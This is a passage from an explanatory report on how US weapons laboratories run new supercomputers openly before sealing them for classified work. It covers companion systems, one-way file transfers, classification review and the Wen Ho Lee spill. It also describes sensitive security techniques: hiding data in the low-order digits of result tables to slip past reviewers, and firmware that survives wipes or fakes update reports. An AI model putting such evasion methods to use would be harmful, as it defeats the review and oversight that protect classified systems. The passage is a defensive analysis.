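The open runs also bring publicity. *Popular Mechanics* gave Sequoia an award in 2012, and the tsunami project won a readers' prize from HPCwire in 2025, as LLNL reported. A scientist choosing an employer might well notice, and work on an open machine gives people a skill that the weapons program needs. But the evidence that this brings in recruits is weak. Henneking's internship came before his work on El Capitan, and he was still at Texas when his team won the prize. Livermore's summer school in data science had more than 1,000 applicants in fiscal year 2018, when Sierra was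 new, but they may have had many other reasons to apply.

### Which gains need an open network

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the machines, paid for them or used them. Their publicity is sometimes careless. In its announcement about the rocket simulation, LLNL first credits El Capitan with more than a quadrillion unknowns, but later gives El Capitan's figure as 500 trillion and attributes the larger one to Frontier. LLNL later described the simulation as a coupled model of fluids and chemistry, although an early version of Wilfong and colleagues' paper leaves out chemical reactions. The laboratory's accounts of faults, such as bent pins and red water, are more convincing because it had little to gain from inventing them.

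None of them shows what would have happened without the unclassified months, because Livermore did not seal Sequoia, Sierra or El Capitan on arrival. The closest comparison is the Meiko machine, which the laboratory moved too early, but it was a much smaller system and is weak evidence of how a modern one would fare.

To find faults, a laboratory has to run demanding programs on the full machine for long enough before anybody depends on the results, but it doesn't need an internet connection. Sequoia's cooling water would have turned red whether the machine was classified or unclassified, and staff can run unclassified test programs on a classified machine. But a laboratory that sealed a machine and started weapons calculations on it the next day would lose the chance to find faults first.

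Vendor support depends only partly on a network connection. Engineers who log in remotely need one, but those who replace parts by hand need only permission to enter the room. That permission should be easier to grant if the disconnected machine has never held secret data. A laboratory could therefore keep some vendor support by isolating a new machine immediately but waiting some months before loading anything classified.

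Research by outsiders benefits most from an open network, since people without clearances can use the machine themselves. Even so, the rocket team did only part of its work before El Capitan moved to the classified network. LLNL says the team then worked with laboratory staff and HPE to use the machine there. Staff with clearances presumably ran the jobs and had the results reviewed before release. This may be practical for one or two favoured projects, but it would be slow for dozens of university groups. A Linpack score is easier to release, because the test solves equations unrelated to weapons. LLNL could in principle run it on either network.

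The weapons program loses machine time during the open period. El Capitan cost about $600 million. Spread over roughly five years of effective use, the figure assumed in Neely's slides for a machine of this kind, that is about $10 million a month, so the five months between El Capitan's acceptance and its move were worth some $50 million. The real cost was probably much lower, because staff would have spent many of those months fixing the machine whichever network it was connected to.

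## What are the smaller unclassified companion systems for?

When El Capitan moved to the classified side in March 2025, everyone without a Q clearance lost access to it. Its companion, Tuolumne, stayed unclassified. Tuolumne has the same AMD processors, network and operating system as El Capitan, but about a tenth as many nodes. Livermore's programmers use it to develop unclassified code, and scientists across the laboratory use it for research. Livermore can also share companion systems with universities and companies, and use them to train people who may later join the weapons program.

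### What people do on a companion

Much of the software used in weapons calculations is unclassified, including libraries such as MFEM, and its programmers need to test changes on the kind of processor El Capitan uses. LLNL sets aside 44 of Tuolumne's 1,152 nodes for debugging and other interactive work. Six nodes run tests that start automatically from GitLab, the laboratory's code repository. Another 1,100 nodes run ordinary queued jobs, each of which can use up to 256 nodes for a day.

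El Capitan has a second, much smaller companion called RZAdams. It has 128 nodes and a peak of 32 petaflops, and is in the Restricted Zone, the part of the open side with tighter access rules. It seems to be mainly for programmers, since LLNL tells developers to use other Restricted Zone machines if somebody is monopolizing it.

Scientists outside the weapons program use the companions for their own research. Before Lassen opened, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics listed cancer drugs, brain injuries, earthquakes and climate among the machine's planned research subjects. Bronis de Supinski, chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, expected a similar mix on Tuolumne, with a lot of materials modelling. He also said scientists who made a particular case could occasionally have brief runs on El Capitan, according to Shilov's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with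 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*.

Sierra ran a job of this kind after it moved to the classified side. In December 2021, a government sponsor asked Livermore to redesign a commercial antibody that no longer worked against the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. McCoy and colleagues report that the team got a significant fraction of Sierra and finished in less than three weeks. Laboratory experiments later showed that the best designs worked against the new variant. The design took more than a million hours of graphics-processor time. Over three weeks, that would keep about 2,000 graphics processors busy, or 11 percent of Sierra's but 63 percent of Lassen's. Livermore may have had other reasons for choosing Sierra, but the project would have left little room for other users on Lassen.

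Vulcan, Sequoia's companion, was partly meant to attract companies. Livermore was setting up an open campus on the east side of its site, where visitors don't need badges or clearances, and it wanted industrial partners to develop code there with Livermore staff. The computing centre named the machine with these partnerships in mind, presumably because Vulcan was the Roman god of the forge. It is unclear how much companies used it.

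Even users of the unclassified systems are not always free to publish. In *Using El Capitan Systems*, LLNL asks anyone who runs pre-release software on Tuolumne, RZAdams or related systems to submit papers and presentations for review first.

Laboratories can also use a companion to train staff. A new programmer waiting for a Q clearance could learn to use Tuolumne's processors, compilers and job scheduler, which are the same as El Capitan's. McCoy and colleagues give this as one reason for buying Vulcan, because scientists who trained on the unclassified side could move efficiently into the weapons program. They don't estimate how many have made that move.

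### How large the companions are

Each companion has the same or very similar hardware to its larger partner, so their peak speeds are easy to compare.

| Classified machine | Peak speed | Companion | Peak speed | Companion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Pacific | 3.9 teraflops | Blue | 0.88 or 0.95 teraflops | 23–24% |
| Sequoia | 20 petaflops | Vulcan | 5 petaflops | 25% |
| Sierra | 125 petaflops | Lassen | 23 petaflops | 18% |
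| El Capitan | 2,746 petaflops | Tuolumne | 289 petaflops | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues give both figures for Blue, the lower one in a floor plan from December 1998. Blue had 352 nodes and Blue Pacific had 1,464, so Blue was also 24 percent of Blue Pacific by node count.

In July 2023, Data Center Dynamics reported de Supinski's forecast that Tuolumne would be roughly 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's size. Tuolumne ended up near the bottom of that range. Its share is slightly higher on the Linpack test, at 12 percent, based on WikiChip's scores of 208 petaflops for Tuolumne and 1,742 for El Capitan. Tuolumne reached 72 percent of its peak in the test and El Capitan reached 63 percent, probably because a larger machine loses more time to communication between nodes.

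The companions' share has fallen by more than half since Vulcan, although they have become much faster. Tuolumne's peak speed is more than 12 times Lassen's and more than twice that of Sierra, the previous weapons machine, but El Capitan is 22 times as fast as Sierra. Counting RZAdams would raise the open share only to about 12 percent, and Sierra's generation also had a small Restricted Zone machine.

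The most likely reason for the fall is money. El Capitan cost about $600 million. If Tuolumne's nodes cost the same as El Capitan's, Tuolumne would have cost about $60 million, and a companion a quarter of El Capitan's size about $150 million. El Capitan also had political help. McCoy and colleagues recall that an early federal budget plan allowed only $250 million for it, too little for an exascale machine. Then Rick Perry, the energy secretary, visited Livermore in March 2018 and asked why the laboratory was not getting one. He told its managers to draw up a budget for one, and NNSA's computing budget rose. Without this help, El Capitan would very likely have been smaller, and a companion the size of Tuolumne would have been a larger share of it.

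A biologist cares mainly about Tuolumne's speed, but a programmer who wants to know how a code will behave on the full classified machine cares more about Tuolumne's size relative to El Capitan. A code that runs on all of Tuolumne has to scale up almost tenfold to fill El Capitan, whereas one that ran on all of Vulcan had to scale up fourfold to fill Sequoia.

Tuolumne still had "limited availability" in December 2024, according to LLNL. It is now in regular service. Lassen was still on LLNL's list of main production machines in July 2025, so unclassified users had both machines for at least some months. It is unclear whether Lassen is still running. LLNL calls it Tuolumne's "predecessor", but LLNL already used that word in 2024, when Lassen was in service.

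### From different designs to the same one

The laboratory's institutional program, M&IC, at first deliberately bought different machines from the weapons program. In the late 1990s, IBM and Silicon Graphics won the contracts for the large weapons machines at Livermore and Los Alamos. Mark Seager, the computing centre's chief architect, worried that too few companies would bid for later ones, so M&IC bought the Compass cluster from Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital soon got into financial trouble, and Compaq and then HP absorbed it. Los Alamos later bought a large machine, ASCI Q, that Compaq had offered. McCoy and colleagues see this as a success for Seager's policy, although an order for 80 processors can hardly have kept a company of Digital's size in the market.

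M&IC's Thunder cluster, installed in 2003, had a clearer effect. This Linux machine had 4,096 Intel processors, cost less than $20 million, and ranked second in the world in June 2004. Livermore was then planning to pay IBM about $230 million for Purple, which was meant to reach 100 teraflops. Seager calculated that a cluster four times the size of Thunder would reach about 90 teraflops for around $80 million.

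NNSA was looking for savings, and Seager's estimate made IBM's price hard to defend, so the laboratory and IBM renegotiated. Purple cost less than $150 million in the end, but it arrived about six months late and fell slightly short of its target. McCoy and colleagues think Thunder most likely saved BlueGene/L, the experimental machine that Livermore was buying from the same budget. IBM's executives were unhappy about losing the money. They had a point, because no company had guaranteed that Thunder would work as a whole, but the laboratory had a working alternative to show them.

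The scientists who used M&IC's clusters bore some of the risk. For example, the computing centre was an early user of Lustre, software that lets many computers share one set of files, and had to scale back its plans for connecting several machines to it.

Some open machines resembled their classified counterparts rather than serving as a hedge. The open system that IBM delivered with Blue Pacific, for example, had similar hardware and software tools to the classified one. Both approaches continued until 2012, when M&IC bought Vulcan, a machine of the same design as Sequoia. McCoy and colleagues describe this as a departure from the original strategy. By then, the weapons program's managers were more confident in their choice of machines and felt less need to hedge. Linux clusters, which had once been M&IC's experiment, were becoming standard for both classified and unclassified work. Identical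 machines also simplified work for people who used both and let the whole laboratory share software.

McCoy and colleagues also say that Livermore runs its open and classified centres with about as many staff as other major sites need for one, which they attribute to common hardware and software. They give no staff numbers, and all three ran the weapons computing program at some point, so this is best read as a claim by the people responsible for the program. Sharing a design plausibly saves work, since one team can learn a new processor or prepare a software fix for both sides. But the laboratory still needs separate accounts, networks and storage, and people with clearances to look after the classified machines.

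The disadvantage of matching designs is that both systems have the same weaknesses. Sequoia had very many slow processors with little memory each, and Vulcan used the same processors. Sequoia was good at running thousands of moderate calculations at once, but Livermore concluded that it should not keep using this kind of design for its largest machines.

Around the time it bought Vulcan, Livermore was trying a different design on a smaller machine called Edge, a cluster for turning data into images that arrived in 2011 with 412 NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). Rob Rieben, who develops physics codes, and Tzanio Kolev of the MFEM project recruited Tingxing Dong, an intern from the University of Tennessee, to get a code called Blast running on Edge. Rieben then showed Brian Pudliner, a leader of weapons code development, the same simulation started simultaneously on GPUs and on ordinary processors.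 The GPUs were clearly faster, and Rieben recalls Pudliner saying something like "Oh man, I want some GPUs." Sierra, installed in 2018, had more than 17,000 GPUs.

The shortage of bidders that worried Seager has since worsened. IBM no longer builds such large machines, and HPE has taken over Cray. Livermore now protects itself mainly with its own operating system, TOSS. If the laboratory can supply the system software, it can also consider companies that have good hardware but no proven software to run it.

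### How early-access systems differ

The companion systems arrive at about the same time as the large machine. Programmers who need to start adapting their codes years earlier use early-access systems instead.

For Sierra, LLNL deployed three smaller systems: Ray in the Collaboration Zone, rzManta in the Restricted Zone, and Shark on the classified side. Programmers could work on public, restricted and classified codes in parallel before Sierra arrived. Sequoia had a much larger forerunner called Dawn, which IBM delivered in 2009 with a peak of 500 teraflops. LLNL used it mainly to develop code for Sequoia.

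El Capitan had five unclassified companion systems, according to Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*: RZNevada, RZVernal, Tioga, Tenaya and Hetchy. They were at various stages of installation and testing from 2021. Programmers used them to move codes from Sierra, while the computing centre checked that TOSS worked with HPE's hardware. Tioga ran the Flux job scheduler. Hetchy received the first prototype of the "Rabbits", storage units that sit close to El Capitan's processors.

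These machines were small only compared with El Capitan. RZVernal alone ranked 123rd in the world in June 2022 (Thomas, 2022, *El Capitan testbed systems rank among top 200*).

The table shows where the main systems belong. It leaves out Hetchy, which is mainly a test system for the computing centre's staff rather than a machine for users' codes.

| Large machine | Type of system | Collaboration Zone | Restricted Zone | Classified side |
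|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Early-access | Ray | rzManta | Shark |
| Sierra | Full design | Lassen | RZAnsel | Sierra |
| El Capitan | Early-access | Tioga | RZNevada, RZVernal | Tenaya |
| El Capitan | Full design | Tuolumne | RZAdams | El Capitan |

RZAdams has the same MI300A processors as El Capitan, while RZVernal, an early-access system, has an older generation. In June 2024, Newswise reported that one rack each from El Capitan, Tuolumne and RZAdams had identical components and the same Linpack score, 19.65 petaflops. RZAdams is easy to mistake for an early-access system because it is also small and appeared before El Capitan was complete.

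Early-access systems can remain useful after the large machine opens. RZVernal was still in service in May 2025. The computing centre planned to keep Hetchy to test software updates before installing them on El Capitan, which spares El Capitan's users some disruption.

### Who pays, and who gets time

ASC and M&IC share the cost of Tuolumne and Lassen. ASC alone pays for RZAdams and RZAnsel, according to LLNL's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*. This split fits how the machines are used, since the two Restricted Zone machines mainly serve people who work on the weapons program's unclassified codes. LLNL now lists a third program for Tuolumne, "Bio", which presumably pays for biological research.

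Weapons programmers therefore have their own time on Tuolumne, as do the laboratory's other scientists. M&IC began by selling programs a share of each machine, and outside collaborators can also buy time. If access depended only on payment, a scientist with a good idea in a program with little money would get none, so M&IC's charter calls for general access for every program and "ample access to the most powerful computing platforms" for the most promising projects. M&IC also has a Grand Challenge program for large scientific calculations.

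The Institutional Computing Executive Group, which oversaw M&IC, initially had 13 members from fields including biology, lasers and environmental science. It sent the laboratory's director an annual report card on M&IC. Eugene Brooks wrote the first one, reporting that researchers got much more done at the shared centre than on their own groups' computers, and could run larger problems. Brooks was not a neutral judge, because he had invented the funding scheme, but the other members had their own programs to protect and initially had little trust in the computing centre.

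### What a companion cannot reproduce

Tuolumne is too small to show many of the problems that El Capitan's users will face. Even the smallest test for El Capitan's readiness milestone needed 2,048 nodes, far more than Tuolumne has. The largest tsunami simulation used more than nine times as many processors as Tuolumne has.

Rare hardware faults are also harder to find on a smaller machine. If each processor failed once in ten years, a calculation using all of Tuolumne would run for about 19 hours between failures, compared with two hours on all of El Capitan. An ordinary job on 256 nodes would fail about once every three and a half days, but it has to stop after one day. About three-quarters of such jobs would finish without a failure, so their owners would learn little about how well their code recovers from one.

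Tuolumne also cannot take classified input. If a code fails only with the shape and materials of a real warhead, a programmer with a clearance has to either investigate on the classified side or find an unclassified problem that makes the code fail in the same way. Finding such a problem can be slow, as Livermore's staff learned in 2019 when IBM had to study Sierra's job-scheduling fault. Lassen's hardware matched Sierra's, but IBM's engineers also needed a program they were allowed to see.

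## What passes between the two sides, and what are the risks?

Livermore's classified machines constantly need files from the open side, such as new versions of unclassified codes and updates from manufacturers. Scientists also need to bring some results out. The laboratory handles both through its File Interchange Service. A file going up to the classified side usually arrives within a quarter of an hour, and the sender is responsible for checking it. A file coming down normally has to be plain text, and two trained reviewers must approve it before an operator carries it out on tape. The machine itself also crosses at the changeover, and it could have something hidden in it that wiping the disks would not remove.

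### Software and data going up

To send a file to the classified side, a user connects to a server on the open side and puts the file in a folder named TO. Within five minutes, the system queues the file for an electronic one-way link, and it then appears in a folder named FROM on the classified side. LLNL does not describe the link's hardware. Such devices, often called data diodes, typically have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back.

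The service once used tape in both directions, according to the *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, an older guide from Livermore Computing, the laboratory's computing centre. The centre still uses tape for very large upward transfers, because the tape system has room for 3 terabytes and the one-way system has room for only 1. Operators write the files to tape and carry it across, generally within four hours.

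Permission to send files to the secure facility is easy to get. Livermore Computing's application form of March 2025, *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, grants it to every user of the service. A computer coordinator must sign the form, and the approval does not expire. LLNL is stricter about where a transfer starts. Nobody can connect to the service directly from outside the laboratory, even through a virtual private network, so an intruder with a stolen password would first have to get into a computer on site.

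LLNL makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and other malware, and for checking that files contain what they should. The laboratory may also scan files automatically without publishing the details. Scanning would catch known viruses, but it is much less useful against a fault or a hidden function in new scientific software. The service also replaces unusual characters in file names with underscores, but only for compatibility, and users can avoid this by packing their files into an archive.

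A 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include, shows how malicious code might get through. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to the project, became one of its maintainers, and then added a hidden way into computers that ran it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins had become about half a second slower. By then the altered version was mainly in test releases of Linux. If nobody had noticed, an administrator could have copied it to a classified network in a routine update.

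A one-way link would stop such a program from sending secrets back, but the program could still do damage inside the isolated system. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, while showing the operators normal readings. In a weapons laboratory, small errors in a simulation might be worse than a crash, because there are no new nuclear tests to expose them. Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause such errors and are far more common than attacks. Rerunning problems with known answers after each software change helps to catch both, though a carefully written malicious program could behave normally during these checks.

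The classified side also extends beyond Livermore. Livermore Computing lists tools for copying files among the three weapons laboratories over a classified network called DisCom. Scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia need this kind of connection to use El Capitan, but a malicious program that got in at one laboratory might be able to reach the others.

Other parts of government are trying to speed up transfers between unclassified and classified systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, has approval to move software between them through an Amazon gateway. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes this as a replacement for slow methods such as burning files to CDs. Faster transfers deliver security fixes sooner, but they also leave less time to discover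 that an update is malicious.

### Results coming down

A secret that leaks to the unclassified side is harder to deal with than a bad file that reaches the classified side, because staff can delete the file and repair the damage, but nobody can retrieve a secret once someone has copied it. Secrets in scientific data are also hard to detect with software. The same column of pressures could describe the Earth's crust or the inside of a warhead, so a reviewer has to know which it is.

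The usual rule is therefore to treat everything on a classified computer as classified until someone has reviewed it. The Defense Security Service (DSS) applied this rule to the Pentagon's contractors. All information on an approved system had that system's classification, and a knowledgeable user had to conduct a comprehensive review before anyone could extract something less sensitive.

At Livermore, most users may not send anything down from the classified side. If they put a file in the TO folder there, it stays in the folder. Users who need to send files down must specify what kinds, get approval from a division leader or department head, and renew that approval every year. The laboratory then assigns these users to a group of derivative classifiers, people with the authority to decide whether a document is classified by applying official guidance.

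Livermore Computing describes a review that begins when the user submits a file and contacts a classifier from the assigned group. The classifier moves the file to an area where the user can no longer change it, copies it to another secure computer and reads it in a text editor. A second classifier has to confirm the decision. If the file fails, the system deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied. If it passes, staff transfer it to the open side by tape, which LLNL says takes another one to two hours. Livermore Computing tells users in a bulletin that there is no electronic link in this direction.

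Reviewers must reject any binary file, meaning one that people cannot read as text. Pictures and films go through a separate process. The ban removes many places to hide information, but it also excludes the weights of an AI model and most of the raw output of a large simulation. Review also limits volume, because one megabyte of text fills several hundred pages and two people could not read a gigabyte carefully.

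Reviewers could also miss a deliberate leak. A malicious program on the classified side could alter the last three digits of every number in a long table of results. If those digits normally look random, a reader would see nothing wrong, yet a table of 100,000 numbers could carry about 125 kilobytes of hidden data, enough for a substantial document. The attacker would need an authorized user to transfer the right file to the unclassified side, and rounding off those digits before release would destroy the hidden data. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this at Livermore.

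A file that passes the review still needs a separate review before its authors release it outside the laboratory, according to the application form.

### How the Omicron antibody designs probably got out

Sierra had been on the classified side for nearly three years when Livermore used it to redesign an antibody against the Omicron variant. Although the work concerned public health, the results still needed a review before they could leave the classified side.

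Medical Xpress' *Team develops computational approach to redesign antibodies for broader effectiveness* (2024), a copy of the laboratory's announcement, says that Sierra ran the molecular dynamics simulations, which model how atoms move. Livermore's scientists also used other computers at the laboratory. The main published accounts do not explain how the results left Sierra, but the team's method offers some clues.

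Desautels, Arrildt and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*, considered changes at 25 positions on the antibody. The preprint, *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron subvariants*, adds that the team allowed 17 possible substitutions at each position, or 425 single changes in all. The team first simulated each change on its own. Its software then used the scores to propose combinations, and a different program, Rosetta Flex, estimated how well each combination would bind to the virus. For molecular dynamics, a combination's score was just the sum of the scores of its single changes.

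If Sierra ran only the molecular dynamics, a million hours of graphics-processor time yielded 425 numbers for each of the three virus variants the team was targeting, a table that would fit on a few sheets of paper.

The whole design process could instead have run on the classified side. Its programs shared their Rosetta Flex results through a central database, which would have been awkward to split between two networks. With everything on the classified side, the team would have needed to bring out only the final designs. It evaluated more than 125,000 candidates, narrowed them to 3,809 and chose 376 for laboratory tests. An antibody's variable parts contain roughly 230 amino acids, each written as one letter, so a list of 376 complete designs would take up less than 100 kilobytes.

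Either file would suit Livermore's text-only route. Most likely, two classifiers read a short list and an operator carried it out on tape, though no public source confirms this. The review must have been quick, because in early January 2022 the team was already choosing the last designs to test at Vanderbilt University.

The file was easy to review because reviewers only had to confirm that it contained antibody data and nothing else. The full record of a simulated earthquake, with billions of grid points, would be much harder to review. Sierra was also used for other unclassified work. LLNL reports that NVIDIA helped improve the performance of Sierra's graphics processors for other COVID-19 research.

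### Spills and the Wen Ho Lee case

Security staff call it a *spill* when classified information reaches a system not approved for it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out the response. It was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for US government computers. Staff identify the information and alert the people responsible through a channel the spill has not affected. They isolate the contaminated system, remove the information, and look for other systems it may have reached. On a shared supercomputer, this could mean searching backups and common file storage while hundreds of people wait to resume work.

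These steps work only if somebody notices the spill. At Los Alamos in the 1990s, noticing one took about five years. Wen Ho Lee, who worked on weapons codes there, moved large quantities of classified files to the unclassified part of the laboratory's network in 1993 and 1994. The files included weapons codes and the input data to run them. He then copied them to portable tapes, and made another tape in 1997.

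Lee had permission to use both parts of the network, and the system let him move files between them without a second person's approval. A monitoring program reportedly flagged his unusual activity at the time, but nobody followed up. The FBI found out about the transfers only in 1999, while investigating him over a separate matter, the suspected loss of information about the W88 warhead to China.

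Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 offences in December 1999. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, and the government dropped the rest. The judge, James Parker, apologized to Lee for how the government had held him and said officials had misled the court. An FBI agent had already admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour.

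In his guilty plea, Lee admitted that he had put defence information on tape without authorization and kept it. The government never proved that he gave anything to China or anyone else, and never charged him over the W88. Lee said he made the tapes in case his work was lost, and later said he had thrown the missing ones away. Investigators searched a landfill for them, but there is no public report that they found any.

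Experts also disagreed about how much harm the files could do. Government witnesses called them some of the country's most important secrets, while some former weapons scientists thought much of the information was already public. The labelling had been unclear too. Many files were marked "Protect as Restricted Data", which the laboratories used for large amounts of computer output that nobody had reviewed in detail. The government assigned formal classification levels only after the investigation began.

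In April 1999 the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, halted classified computing at all three weapons laboratories while they tightened security. Livermore's older transfer manual may date from the aftermath, because under it each part of the laboratory could make downward transfers once it had rebuilt its group of reviewers and revised its policy. Under Livermore's present rules, anyone trying to repeat what Lee did would need a manager's approval and two reviewers. Those rules would not stop someone who could attach a storage device to a classified computer, so the laboratories also have to control ports, portable media and what people carry out of the building.

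### What can survive a wipe

El Capitan's main file system was empty after the changeover, but disks are only one place where malicious code can hide. Many components, including network cards, solid-state drives and processor boards, contain *firmware*, software stored on the component that controls how it starts and operates. Wiping a disk and reinstalling the operating system normally leave the firmware unchanged.

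LoJax, malware that the security company ESET found in 2018, hid in the firmware that starts a computer. It could survive a new operating system and even a new disk because it reinstalled the rest of the malware each time the computer started.

The most attractive target for an attacker in a large machine may be the management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board. It lets administrators remotely switch the server on, monitor its temperature and reinstall its software. Whoever controls it may be able to control the server too.

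In 2019, researchers at Eclypsium, an American security company, published a test that resembles a changeover on a very small scale. They rented a server from IBM's cloud, added a user account to its management controller and made a harmless change to the controller's firmware. They returned the server and later rented the same one again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware on these controllers before passing a server to another customer.

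Checking the version number is not enough. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz described malicious firmware on the management controllers of some HP servers. The firmware blocked updates while reporting that they had succeeded. These were ordinary business servers, and El Capitan's controllers have a different design, but the same method could work on any controller that reports its own firmware status.

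Someone could also alter the hardware. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance devices. Bloomberg claimed in 2018 that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

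### What the open months add

No public evidence shows that anyone has compromised a weapons supercomputer during its open period and kept that access after the machine moved to the classified side. This is only mildly reassuring, because the laboratories would probably keep such a discovery secret. The reasons to worry come from attacks on other open systems and from experiments like Eclypsium's.

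In May 2020, intruders forced academic supercomputing centres in several European countries to disconnect their machines, including ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer, in Edinburgh. The intruders logged in with stolen SSH credentials and used one centre to reach others. They installed cryptocurrency-mining software on some systems, but their purpose on others was less clear. ARCHER's operators made all users replace their passwords and SSH keys. The intrusions show the value of LLNL's advice to keep separate keys for each zone. Public accounts don't report that the intruders changed any firmware.

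NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security* (2024) divides a typical supercomputer into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. Outside users arrive through the access zone, which is the most exposed because it has to face an external network. The division helps because ordinary users should have no route to the management zone, where administrators can change firmware. NIST also notes that security measures can slow a supercomputer, so operators have a reason to leave some out of the computing zone.

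An outside scientist would have had to get past those barriers to leave anything permanent on El Capitan. This may be easier on a new machine, because its software is unfinished and administrators are constantly changing settings. The manufacturer's engineers need deep access to repair the machine, so an attacker might gain more by stealing an engineer's credentials than a scientist's.

The open months also give outsiders time to study the machine, though much of what they could learn is already in LLNL's public documentation. The companion system makes this exposure permanent, because an attacker who found a weakness in Tuolumne's operating system could expect to find it in El Capitan's too. The attacker would still need a way across the air gap, but could test the attack on similar hardware first. The similarity also helps the laboratory, because its staff can find and fix the same weakness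 on Tuolumne.

### Defences

Reinstalling the system software from a trusted copy removes most ordinary intrusions, provided the copy has stayed out of the open machine's reach. Firmware needs separate treatment. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), NIST recommends that computers accept only firmware updates with a valid digital signature, detect unauthorized changes, and be able to restore a good version. These checks have to start from something that malicious firmware cannot rewrite, such as code built permanently into a chip.

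Each of El Capitan's thousands of nodes has several components that run firmware, so staff would need to automate the checks and investigate any component whose result differed from those of thousands of supposedly identical ones. They could also remove a sample of memory chips and read them directly, which would reveal any false reports from a controller. Livermore has published little about how it checks firmware during a changeover.

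A signature does not protect against an attacker who has broken into the manufacturer's systems, and reinstalling firmware does not remove an extra chip. The laboratories depend on supply-chain controls for these threats. A buyer can ask where each important part comes from, keep shipments under guard, and compare delivered boards with the approved design. US law also allows the energy secretary to exclude suppliers from certain national security purchases if they pose a risk. Even a machine that goes straight to the classified side needs these controls, because commercial factories made its parts.

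## How have Los Alamos and Sandia done it, and what happened with Venado?

Los Alamos has also run other large weapons supercomputers, including Roadrunner and Trinity, on unclassified work first. Sandia once had a single computer in which nearly half the processors could be switched between classified and unclassified work. In 2025 Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network after about a year of unclassified research. Venado now runs o3, a model that OpenAI had already trained.

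### Roadrunner and its successors

In May 2008, Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, became the first computer to sustain a petaflop. It was still at IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie, New York. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* says the first phase of the project had already given Los Alamos a 71-teraflop cluster, which had been doing classified weapons work for almost a year. The weapons program could therefore use that cluster while the full machine ran unclassified problems.

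Roadrunner's unusual design made a trial especially useful. Each node combined two ordinary AMD processors with four accelerators, which IBM had developed from the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Programmers had to divide their codes between the two kinds of processor, and few had done this before.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advancing Science & Programming* (2008), the laboratory planned about four months of research on the full machine in early 2009, partly to help stabilize it after acceptance. The laboratory's release *Science at the petascale* (2009) reports that the open period lasted six months and ended in September. The move to classified computing was beginning in late October.

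A committee chose ten unclassified projects from across the laboratory. One team built a family tree of HIV from many genetic sequences, which might help vaccine researchers, and another modelled the expansion of the universe. Others worked on subjects closer to weapons, such as thermonuclear burn and how materials break apart under shock waves. The best-known projects on El Capitan, by contrast, came from universities.

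Los Alamos also planned to buy more Roadrunner hardware for open science, which led to Cerrillos, an unclassified machine of the same design with about 12 percent of Roadrunner's speed. Los Alamos had both an open period and a companion system for this generation, much as Livermore did with Sequoia and Vulcan.

Roadrunner stayed on the classified side until the laboratory retired it. *End of the road for Roadrunner* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2013) gives the date as 31 March 2013. The six open months were about an eighth of its working life at Los Alamos, a larger share than Sequoia spent open. The machine did not go back to outside scientists after it was retired. R&D World reported that Los Alamos researchers would spend a month experimenting with its operating system and with ways to compress memory before it was dismantled.

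By then all three laboratories were using Cielo, which was slightly faster than Roadrunner and took up less space. Los Alamos had installed it in 2010 for just under $54 million. It is unclear whether Cielo had a comparable open period, but its successor, Trinity, did. Trinity arrived in two parts with different Intel processors. Scientists ran unclassified problems on the first part in 2016 and on the second in 2017, before Los Alamos joined the two on the classified side.

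Crossroads, which replaced Trinity in 2023, also fits the pattern less clearly. Los Alamos appears to have kept Rocinante, a smaller machine with similar Intel processors, for unclassified testing. Rocinante would then be closer to Livermore's RZAdams than to Tuolumne, since its main users would be programmers preparing codes.

### Sandia's switchable machine

Red Storm, which Cray built to Sandia's design, began work in 2005 and could serve classified and unclassified users at the same time. Its 10,368 compute processors formed a three-dimensional grid, and special cabinets could break the connections at two places to divide the grid into three sections. The 2,688 processors at one end normally did classified work, while the same number at the other end did unclassified work. Staff could connect the 4,992 processors in the middle to either end, giving that side up to 7,680 processors, or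 74 percent of the machine. Sandia could also join all three sections for a single very large calculation.

Each end had its own disks and login computers. The processors in the middle had no disks, so they kept no files between jobs. To move the middle section, staff had to stop its work, clear its memory, change the connections and restart it. A machine like Sierra, with a solid-state drive in every node, would have needed far more cleaning before its processors could return to the open side. Sandia had already used a similar arrangement on ASCI Red, its late-1990s machine.

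The arrangement suited urgent work. In early 2008, Sandia used Red Storm for calculations that helped the US Navy shoot down a failing spy satellite carrying toxic fuel. Without a switchable machine, a laboratory has to fit such a job among its other classified work or make room on a system that is already sealed, as Livermore did with Sierra for work on the Omicron antibody.

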